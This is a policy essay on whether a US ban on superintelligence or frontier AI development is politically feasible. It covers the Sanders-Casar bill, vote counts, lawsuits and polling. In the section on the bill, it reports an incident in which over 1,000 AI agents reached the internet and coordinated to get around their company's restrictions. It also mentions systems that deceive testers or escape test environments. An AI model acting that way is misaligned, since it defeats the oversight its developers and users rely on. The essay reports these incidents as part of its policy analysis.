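# Whether a ban on advanced AI development is politically feasible, and what a US federal AI regulator would change

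## What counts as a ban, and what it means to call one infeasible

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building more capable ones. A few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, do much of that work. Some of their leaders say it could end in disaster. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to the news agency AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The main worry is superintelligence, AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across most domains. Scientists, campaigners and some members of Congress have proposed outlawing superintelligence or stopping frontier development altogether.

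Many people who worry about advanced AI still reject a ban on developing it. They think that Congress would never pass one, that a ban in the West alone would only help China, and that a worldwide ban would collapse because countries would distrust each other and cheat. They conclude that a federal regulator is the most anyone can realistically get. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which ban they mean and what they mean by "never".

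### Bans, pauses, pacing and licensing

A ban is a legal prohibition on developing some class of AI systems, with no date or condition that automatically ends it. A pause, or moratorium, is a halt that ends on a set date or once a stated condition is met. Pacing means slowing the development of more capable models without stopping it. Licensing prohibits developers from building or releasing each system until a government agency approves it. Actual proposals mix these, so it is more useful to compare them by what they forbid, where they apply, and what ends them than by what they are called.

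The best-known call for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology. Its signatories (31,810 by the institute's count) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Labs could continue working on weaker systems and making existing ones safer. The pause had to "include all key actors", which in practice meant leading developers worldwide. The signatories wanted companies to stop voluntarily and governments to impose a moratorium only if that could not happen quickly. They also wanted "new and capable regulatory authorities dedicated to AI".

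Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, declined to sign the letter. He wrote in TIME that a six-month pause would be better than nothing but was too little, and that advanced AI development should be shut down entirely.

The institute's next large appeal came on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories, who now number 134,015, called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last at least until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support for their doing so. The target is much narrower than in 2023. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI "capable of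 outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". Under such a ban, a company could keep training models better than today's as long as it wasn't aiming for superintelligence.

The signatories disagree about whether the text calls for a ban. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban", although it mentions no country or treaty. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in the press release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. On the definitions above, it does seem to be a ban, though one that its supporters can imagine lifting. The two conditions are a minimum for lifting the prohibition, but nothing in the text ends it once they are met, and nobody has the job of judging whether they are.

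Draft legislation is harder to classify. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, circulated a bill to halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) would let this work resume only after Congress had passed laws requiring, among many other things, federal approval of AI products before release, and only if one of those laws expressly ended the moratorium. Because ending it would take a new act of Congress, the moratorium would be about as permanent as any other statute, and licensing would follow it. The moratorium would apply to the United States, but the bill would also bar exports of computing hardware to AI data centers in countries without comparable laws.

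Sanders's later Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines a ban on superintelligence with a pause on advanced development until a federal agency exists, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In early December 2026, a group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, defended the halt to AP as a pause that would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good law. Someone who says "a ban is infeasible" could mean any of these proposals, and the reasons differ for each. A halt to all frontier training would affect every leading company's current business, while a ban on superintelligence alone would affect what those companies hope to build.

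### What "feasible" means

Political philosophers have a small literature on this word, prompted by how often people use it to dismiss an idea without further argument. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility* (2012), start from the rough thought that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about. They then split that thought into two tests, a categorical one and a comparative one. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, gives both tests a formula. An outcome $O$ passes the categorical test if some agent has some action $A$ available that gives it any chance at all:

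$$P(O \mid A) > 0$$

Only hard constraints can make an outcome fail. These are chiefly the limits of logic and of natural law, but Lawford-Smith adds some that hold only for a time, such as the absolute limit of a construction budget. The comparative test asks how likely the outcome is if an agent takes the best action open to it:

$$\text{feasibility of } O = P(O \mid A_{\text{best}})$$

Soft constraints lower this number without bringing it to zero. Lawford-Smith's main examples are economic systems, entrenched institutions, culture and other people's motivation. The agent's own reluctance does not count, since otherwise anyone could escape a duty by refusing to perform it. Feasibility therefore depends on who would be acting. She points out that it is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to lift North Korea's restrictions on leaving the country, but not very feasible for Australia to take in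 North Koreans while he keeps them. Similarly, President Trump could enact a ban that had passed Congress just by signing it, while for Sanders, Trump's unwillingness to sign is one of the largest obstacles.

Lawford-Smith also counts an outcome's stability as part of its feasibility, so a ban that one Congress passes and the next repeals would rate low on feasibility. For AI, then, political feasibility is the chance that a serious coalition could get a measure enacted and keep it in force if it tried.

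The "if it tried" condition is contentious. David Wiens objects in *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* that an analysis which assumes people try will miss whatever stops them from trying. This is a fair worry here, because a senator may privately favor a ban but never say so for fear of donors or party leaders, and then the coalition whose chances we are estimating does not exist. Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, partly answers this objection by treating the decision to act as a separate step, which can itself be easy or hard. His example is a group of workers who might win a strike but struggle to start one.

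Feasibility also changes over time. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, gives the example of same-sex marriage in the United States. Support rose from 12.6 percent of Americans in 1988 to 54.9 percent in 2014, and the Supreme Court legalized it nationwide in 2015. Wiens would reply that it had been feasible all along, by a long and complicated route. Silva thinks this gets the 1980s wrong, because the chances were low then, and the comparative test seems to support him. The example is only partly encouraging for a ban on AI, because Silva attributes some of the change to younger generations replacing older ones, and people who expect superintelligence within a decade cannot wait for that. They need opinion to change within a few years. There is some sign that it can. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at an institute that wants mandatory audits of frontier developers,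 told AP that she is more optimistic about federal regulation than she was a year ago, though the same events may not have helped a ban as much.

Whether a ban is feasible is a separate question from whether it would be good. Gilabert warns against letting value judgments influence estimates of feasibility, because we need separate estimates of both to make a decision. In his example, strikers can demand a 20 percent raise, which they probably won't get, or 10 percent, which they probably will. Desperate workers should settle for 10 percent, but workers who could withstand a loss might reasonably hold out for 20. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ban had a one in twenty chance of success and a regulator had a one in two chance. Campaigning for the ban would then be the better bet only if a ban were more than ten times as valuable as a regulator, ignoring the downsides of a failed campaign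 and any effect of one campaign on the other. People who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone may well believe a ban is that valuable. Dismissing it as infeasible leaves out this comparison of value and likelihood.

### The argument, step by step

Few people set out the case against a ban in full. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. Washington will not pass a ban.
2. A ban by the West alone would hand the lead in AI to China.
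3. China and the United States will not both sign a global ban.
4. If they did sign, either could cheat without detection.
5. So a regulator is the realistic choice.

The argument needs this many steps because it covers two kinds of ban. A Western ban is one that the United States and its allies would adopt without China. The case against it rests mainly on the votes in Washington and the fear of losing the lead. A global ban would also need Washington's acceptance, along with Beijing's consent and some way of catching violators.

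No claim in the list rests on a law of logic or nature that would make a ban impossible. Congress has the power to outlaw a line of research, and two governments have the power to sign a treaty. So a ban probably passes the categorical test, and "could never" is too strong. But this does little to show that a ban is feasible. Lawford-Smith argues that even if every country could do its share to end global poverty, that alone would not make ending it feasible, because no single agent controls what the others do. A global AI ban has the same structure. The claim about cheating comes closest to a hard constraint. If no existing method could reveal a secret training run, a treaty could not be verified this year, however willing the governments were, although someone might invent a method later.

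Unlike the other claims, the claim about China's lead concerns what would happen after a Western ban, so it is primarily a reason not to want one. It affects feasibility indirectly, because legislators who believe it would vote against a ban, and because pressure for repeal would build if Chinese models pulled ahead.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion does not follow unless someone also shows that a regulator has a better chance than a ban of getting through the same Congress and past the same president, and by how much. The two options also overlap, because a regulator could have the power to order a halt, at least for one developer. One leading regulatory bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend development of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring.

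The clearest recent statement of the case is Amodei (2026), a November essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. (He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.) These are reasons to think a stop undesirable. None of them concerns votes in Congress or directly supports "infeasible". The first does assume something about feasibility, that authoritarian states would carry on while democracies stopped, and it would lose most of its force under a global pause that everyone kept.

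Amodei appears to accept something like this. The findings in Sanders's data-center draft quote him as saying in 2026 that he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. They also report that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing. Amodei now wants to "slow down enough" to get through a dangerous stretch, with legislation to back it, which is different from stopping. Still, he would lose a great deal from a ban, so his claim that one is infeasible is weak evidence on its own. The claim may also discourage legislators from trying for a pause, since they would be hearing from the industry's most safety-minded chief executive that it cannot happen.

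### Washington in December 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They take over in January 2027, but President Trump keeps the veto. He prefers what he calls "self-policing", and in September he and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that any AI bill will have to get past an administration that wants light regulation. House Republicans hope to pass an AI bill co-written by Jay Obernolte of California before they lose their majority on 3 January, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование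 ИИ* (2026). Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who wrote the FRONTIER Act with him, is reworking that bill and may go ahead without him. Her outline would let states keep stricter AI laws. The administration has so far tried to override such laws through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast notes in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). AP found no clear consensus in Congress on which core ideas a final bill could include.

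## The US bill to ban superintelligence and the votes it would need

Sanders and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Having a specific bill makes it possible to count the votes for a ban.

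### What the bill would do

The bill would permanently ban any person or company from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence is running and has set rules and a process for reviewing models, according to the sponsors' release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted. Licensing would then replace the pause for systems short of superintelligence. Companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

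An executive department would control when this pause ends, whereas ending Sanders's data-center moratorium would have required a new act of Congress. A president who wanted fast progress could nominate a secretary who wrote weak rules within a few months, while a president who wanted development stopped could leave the department unfinished for years. Unless the statute set firm minimum standards for the rules, the length and value of the pause would depend heavily on who was president.

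People who broke or tried to get around the rules would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", under which the government could force a company to dissolve, cancel its charter and permanently end its business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). No administration seems likely to dissolve Google over a disputed reading of a statute, so the prison terms would probably be the stronger deterrent.

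The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls to stop anyone in the world from building superintelligence. But its domestic rules would apply regardless, so American companies would have to stop even if China had not agreed to do the same. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory pause on those terms.

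Sanders and Casar present the bill as holding companies to their own promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes earlier commitments by Meta and OpenAI to halt development if they could not keep it safe, and a similar 2023 commitment by Anthropic. It also cites recent incidents in which these companies' systems escaped control. In July, for example, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found their own way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

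### Whether the definition already covers models on sale

Sanders and Casar gave two definitions of the superintelligence their bill would ban. Their September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as a system that can "match or exceed" human thinking in a wide range of fields or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their September 23 release defines it as an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Both definitions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

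The September 3 wording might ban GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on the day of the first announcement. Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that equals human reasoning without surpassing it. If he is right, Astra matches human performance across a broad range of domains, and the wording would ban it. OpenAI would then have to stop offering it, and the new agency, which has the job of supervising "the destruction of artificial superintelligence", would presumably have to supervise Astra's destruction, even though companies had already started using it.

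Astra would be more likely to stay legal under the September 23 wording, which covers only systems that exceed people in most domains. Equaling people, or exceeding them in many domains, would no longer be enough. But neither version specifies which humans to compare with. A prosecutor could argue that Astra already exceeds an average adult answering written questions in most domains, but it would be much harder to argue that it exceeds the best specialist in each field. The Future of Life Institute's appeal avoids this problem by requiring a system to outperform "all humans". American courts tend to read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favor, which would help OpenAI, but few executives would want to rely on that when they could face 20 years in prison.

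The phrase about easy modification, which appears in nearly the same form in a Senate bill from the previous year, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), adds another difficulty. The phrase is sensible, because without it a company could build a system just short of the banned threshold and let its customers finish it. But developers can often get much more out of a model by giving it better tools or a little extra training, and nobody knows how much more until someone tries. A company could therefore break the law with a model that had passed every test at release.

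A different provision, which Casar highlighted, is the most likely to affect existing models. It would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", regardless of how their abilities compare with humans'. These characteristics include a system's ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If deceiving humans includes what OpenAI's agents did in July, at least one company has already built systems with a precursor characteristic. The remedy would probably be milder, because the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, assuming that developers know how to remove them.

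All of these descriptions come from summaries, so the change from "match" to "exceeds" may only be loose paraphrase. The sponsors will still have to choose whether the definition covers current models such as Astra. If it does, the bill would take away a product already in use, and would lose votes for that reason alone. If it clearly spares every current model, it might not apply until a company had already built what the bill is meant to prevent. The pause and the precursor rules partly solve this, since they would stop development earlier, but the industry would fight those provisions hardest.

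### The plans of Khanna and El-Sayed

Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, supports the Sanders-Casar bill and has a narrower one of his own, the Human Control Over AI Act. It would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. The bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. Khanna describes it as AI that people no longer train because it can train itself, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*.

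Khanna's approach has a political advantage over a ban defined by comparison with humans. He says the technology he wants to ban does not exist yet, so no customer would lose anything. But the line he draws may not be any clearer. The Sanders-Casar release says that AI systems can already "automate research to build smarter AI". If both statements are right, the prohibited activity begins somewhere between AI that does some of the research and AI that does all of it, and a statute would have to specify where. Khanna's emphasis may be shifting. On 4 December, IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026) reported that he had told an unofficial hearing on US-China AI and cyber risks that Congress should regulate and tax AI to protect jobs.

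Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic senator-elect from Michigan, went from favoring an AI regulator to favoring a ban during his campaign. His first AI plan called for an agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration. In September, after researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the technology could end humanity, El-Sayed said his plan did not go far enough and backed a pause (Common Dreams, *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause*, 2026).

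El-Sayed's October plan, published for the campaign in *AI Under Control* (Avachat, 2026), builds on the Sanders-Casar bill and goes further. It would permanently ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. The pause could not end until independent scientists certified safety, and construction of new AI data centers would also have to wait. Companies would have to report within 24 hours any system that escaped its test environment or deceived its testers. In one passage, El-Sayed calls for development to stop until guardrails "ensure all risks to human safety are eliminated". Read literally, this would make the pause permanent, because no technology in use meets that standard.

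His victory shows that a candidate can win a Michigan Senate seat while calling for a halt to frontier AI. It is weaker evidence of whether voters wanted a halt, because the cost of living dominated the election.

### Counting the votes

Bills expire at the end of each Congress, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs after 3 January 2027. Democrats won at least 259 House seats, with three races still open in late November, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). Their 56 senators include Sanders and another independent who votes with them.

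A bill needs 218 votes to pass the House if every member votes. In the Senate, opponents can use the filibuster to keep debate going indefinitely, and ending it takes 60 votes. If the president vetoes the bill, Congress can override him only with two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate at full attendance. If a step needs $T$ votes and $d$ of the $D$ Democrats vote no, the number of Republicans required is

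$$R = \max(0,\; T - D + d)$$

The table shows the result if every Democrat votes yes, and the result if about one in ten Democrats vote no (26 in the House and 6 in the Senate).

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed, all Democrats in favor | Republicans needed, one Democrat in ten against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 | 10 |
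| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 | 57 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 | 17 |

With no Democratic defections, an override would need the votes of 31 House Republicans, or 28 if Democrats won all three open House races. Either way, it would need nearly one in five House Republicans and a quarter of Senate Republicans.

A united Democratic Party would need four Republican votes, all in the Senate, if Trump signed the bill, and 42 across the two chambers if he vetoed it. Abolishing the filibuster would remove the need for those four votes but would not make a veto easier to override. The Republican votes also depend on each other and on Trump. If he came to favor a ban, he would bring many more than four senators with him, and if he opposed one, each Republican voting to override would be defying a president of their own party. A ban therefore probably has little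 chance of passing against his wishes by a vote or two.

All of this optimistically assumes that nearly all Democrats would vote for the bill. The sponsors' announcements name only Sanders and Casar. Adding Khanna and El-Sayed makes four known supporters among the 315 or more Democrats and allied independents in the next Congress. Others may well favor the bill, but most have not publicly supported it. The sponsors wanted it to be a top priority if Democrats won both houses, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Democrats did win both, but the agenda they are preparing for the first 100 days focuses on living costs, health care and investigations of the administration. If party leaders never bring the bill to the floor, it will fail without a veto.

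Any other AI bill that Trump opposed, including one to create a strong regulator, would need the same 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes. A regulator bill therefore has a better chance than a ban only if it attracts more Republicans and moderate Democrats, or if Trump would sign it.

### Trump's position on slowing AI

On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would not stifle AI, which he described as bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Common Dreams quoted him as saying, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." According to Roll Call, he also rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins the race to superintelligence wins overall. El-Sayed's campaign also quotes Trump as calling the existential threat from AI a "hoax".

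It is less clear whether he has considered what the bill would ban. In that speech, he announced that government documents would say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. So when he promises to encourage superintelligence, he seems to mean AI in general. On the morning of his meeting with Chinese President Xi Jinping later that week, he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence exactly where it is and that China felt the same, according to VirasoroVirtual's *Ro Khanna pide un tratado entre EE.UU. y China* (2026). Given everything else he has said, he almost certainly meant that he wanted no new limits, though out of context the remark could be read as a call to freeze AI at its current level.

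His confusion leaves a little room for him to change his mind, since he has never publicly considered a ban on superintelligence that left the rest of the industry alone. But he has resisted much weaker measures. His June executive order only set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Before the midterms he also promised to "veto everything" if Democrats won Congress. On 20 November he sounded more flexible, at least about a health care deal with them, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). Unless a disaster changes his mind, the earliest realistic opening for a ban is January 2029, when the next president takes office. A sympathetic president would still need 60 votes in the Senate or a majority there willing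 to abolish the filibuster.

### Who supports the bill, and who could join them

Some of the bill's supporters work at the companies it would restrain. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it, saying that superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, said that existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the current path. Khanna says that many engineers and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also support his proposals, while some executives oppose them. A few named employees don't show what their colleagues think, but their support makes it harder for opponents to argue that only people who don't understand the technology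 want to ban it.

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, responded more coolly. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Seven weeks later, his group joined a lawsuit to freeze frontier development at five companies, which is no more measured than a ban on superintelligence. Whatever the reason, a group's refusal to endorse one bill is evidently a poor guide to what it will support a couple of months later.

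Republican leaders object mainly because of competition with China. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who loses the speakership in January, warned that China would overtake the United States if the federal government and the states regulated AI, according to Common Dreams' *El-Sayed Releases Policy Proposal to Get AI Development 'Under Control'*. He has also urged Congress not to impose a moratorium and stressed corporate responsibility instead. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on China, doubts that Beijing would honor an agreement.

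Other Republicans want more control over AI than Trump does, but the measures they have backed stop short of banning superintelligence:

- Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. The text introduced in the U.S. Senate would bar companies from deploying advanced systems unless they gave the Department of Energy the information it needs to evaluate them, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day.
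- Representative Mike Lawler of New York sponsored the Stop Rogue AI Act with a New Jersey Democrat, Josh Gottheimer. It would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely, Common Dreams reported.
- Governor Spencer Cox of Utah said that the federal government needs to play "a much bigger role" on AI and called himself embarrassed by Congress's response, in CBS News' *Abdul El-Sayed says public oversight needed on AI*. He has no vote in Congress.
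- Mike Rogers, whom El-Sayed beat in Michigan, supported a one-year moratorium on AI data centers in the state.

Steve Bannon, Trump's former White House adviser, also attended a September conference on AI at which Sanders appeared. These people do not amount to a count of votes for a ban. Hawley's bill comes closest to one, and a senator who would fine a company $1 million a day for skipping an evaluation might accept a licensing system, but prison terms for developing a whole class of systems would be a much larger step. It looks plausible that four Republican senators would support mandatory testing, but not that eleven would vote to override a Trump veto of a ban, at least not in 2027.

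### Asking a court to order a halt

On 12 November, four nonprofits sought limits on AI development through the courts, which requires no votes in Congress and no presidential signature. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. They asked for an order forbidding each company to develop or deploy any system more capable than its best current model (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). The order would also stop work on AI that improves itself without human oversight, according to Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*.

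The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows courts to stop unlawful business practices. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, citing past incidents and future dangers. They also argue that the companies violate California policies on safe AI development and unauthorized access to computers. A separate state law prevents developers from claiming in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The complaint draws much of its evidence of the danger from the companies themselves, including a 10 November filing in which Anthropic told the Securities and Exchange Commission that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe.

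The proposed order avoids the Sanders-Casar bill's problem with definitions. OpenAI could keep Astra and would only have to refrain from building a more capable model, so nobody would have to decide whether Astra matches a human. A court would still need a way to measure "more capable", and people would argue about a new model that was better at coding but worse at medicine, though they would at least be arguing about test results.

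State officials have also asked courts to restrict AI development. Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June. In September he asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and that motion was still pending when the nonprofits sued, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. In October, eight states brought suits that would, among other things, bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Uthmeier's motion is notable because an elected Republican is seeking a conditional halt at a leading developer, though his original complaint was mostly about harm to children.

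The nonprofits are still unlikely to win. A single judge would have to order five very large companies to halt their main work under a state business-practices law, and higher courts would have to leave the order in place through years of appeals. Congress could also undercut the case by passing a law that preempts, or overrides, state laws on the same subject, although most such bills would also need 60 Senate votes. An order would bind only the five defendants, so any other developer, in the United States or in China, could keep training until it caught up.

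## Public opinion, elections and lobbying money

Members of Congress could change their minds about a ban if enough voters demanded one. Most Americans tell pollsters that they want AI development to slow down, and some polls find that large majorities want to stop parts of it. But these people may not care enough to base their votes on the issue, and they face a well-funded industry.

### Polls on stopping, slowing and regulating AI

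Pollsters asked about limits on AI repeatedly in September 2026, while AI researchers' warnings were in the news. Data for Progress, a left-leaning firm, asked voters about the Sanders-Casar bill itself, and Common Dreams reported the results in *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) covered a Politico survey about a pause, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covered a Reuters/Ipsos survey about slowing down. CBS News published its own poll in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Three months earlier, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors AI regulation, had asked voters to choose between rival policies for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

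| Pollster and date | Sample | What it asked about | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June | 1,007 likely voters | Required safeguards against a ban, and against no regulation | Safeguards preferred to both | AI Policy Institute |
| Data for Progress, published 9 September | More than 1,300 likely voters | A pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose | Common Dreams |
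| Public First (a London firm) for Politico, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | Pausing development or continuing it | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know | The Blaze |
| YouGov for CBS News, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Slowing AI or stopping it | Slowing favored, "very few" for stopping completely | CBS News |
| Ipsos for Reuters, ending 20 September | 1,277 adults | Whether slowing AI would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad | The Straits Times |

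Support for a pause was 20 points lower in Politico's poll than support for the Sanders-Casar proposal had been in the Data for Progress poll a few days earlier. Opposition was only six points higher. Most of the gap consists of people with no opinion, who made up 22 percent of Politico's sample and about 7 percent of Data for Progress's. One poll sampled likely voters and the other sampled all adults, so this isn't a clean test of wording. Still, many people seem to support a pause when a pollster describes a bill with guardrails, and become unsure when the alternative is continuing development. The news doesn't explain the drop, since Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Amodei's call for a slower pace should have made a pause more popular.

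The CBS result, which looks the worst for a ban, was about "stopping AI completely," a much bigger step than banning superintelligence. Respondents may have pictured losing tools they already use. In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 50 percent of Americans called AI good for them personally, though 57 percent called it bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

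The AI Policy Institute's poll is the most useful for comparing support for a ban with support for regulation. Its questions paired each option with the strongest objection to it, so the answers are probably closer to what people would say after hearing a campaign against a ban. Voters chose mandatory safety and security standards whenever those were an option. They may also support a ban, since someone who ranks standards first and a ban a close second still counts as preferring standards. The Sanders-Casar bill includes both standards and a ban.

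Support for regulation also depends on how the question describes it. The advocacy group Demand Progress cites two polls that both warned respondents about slower progress. In Gallup's poll, 80 percent still wanted the government to put AI safety first, but only 57 percent in the other poll wanted more government oversight of AI companies. The goal of safety seems to be more popular than government enforcement of it. None of these results directly measures support for a new agency, although most respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to have a major role in setting safety standards.

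Mentioning China can push people toward either faster AI development or more caution. CBS and YouGov found that most Americans think the United States must develop AI faster than China does. But when Reuters and Ipsos asked which mattered more, 73 percent chose safe and responsible development and 23 percent chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. In an October poll by AP and the research center NORC, about eight in ten adults called it very or extremely important to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. People seem to want to beat China but care more about safety. That doesn't mean they accept that China might build superintelligence first, which is how opponents would describe a Western ban.

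In September 2023, 63 percent of voters told YouGov that regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) put support for an "immediate pause" at 64 percent. The institute also found 73 percent in favor of slow, heavily regulated development. These questions differ too much to show a trend, but roughly two-thirds of Americans have been willing to endorse something like a ban since 2023, and Congress has not passed one.

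### How much voters care

One reason is that few people vote on AI. In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1 percent of voters picked AI as their most important issue and another 3 percent picked it second. By comparison, 46 percent picked the cost of living first or second.

The midterm exit polls seem to contradict this. According to NBC News, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The figure almost certainly comes from the AP Voter Poll, which the research firm SSRS ran for NBC, AP and five other news organizations. According to Boston 25 News' *What to know about The AP Voter Poll*, SSRS interviewed about 75,000 voters before election day and planned to interview about 25,000 more at polling places, so the sample was more than large enough.

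The 56 percent may include voters with no opinion on superintelligence. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* breaks the figure into 23 percent who said "crucial" and 33 percent who said "major", and describes both groups as talking about data centers. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* describes the subject as AI and data centers. On either description, a voter could have answered "crucial" out of fury about an electricity bill.

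Voters could also call as many issues "major" as they liked. Roughly nine in ten called government corruption a major issue, and about as many said the same of the cost of living (CBS News, 2026), so 56 percent for AI is fairly low. When voters had to choose a single issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. AI probably mattered more in November than in June, but there's little sign that it decided many votes on its own.

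### Ballot measures and winning candidates

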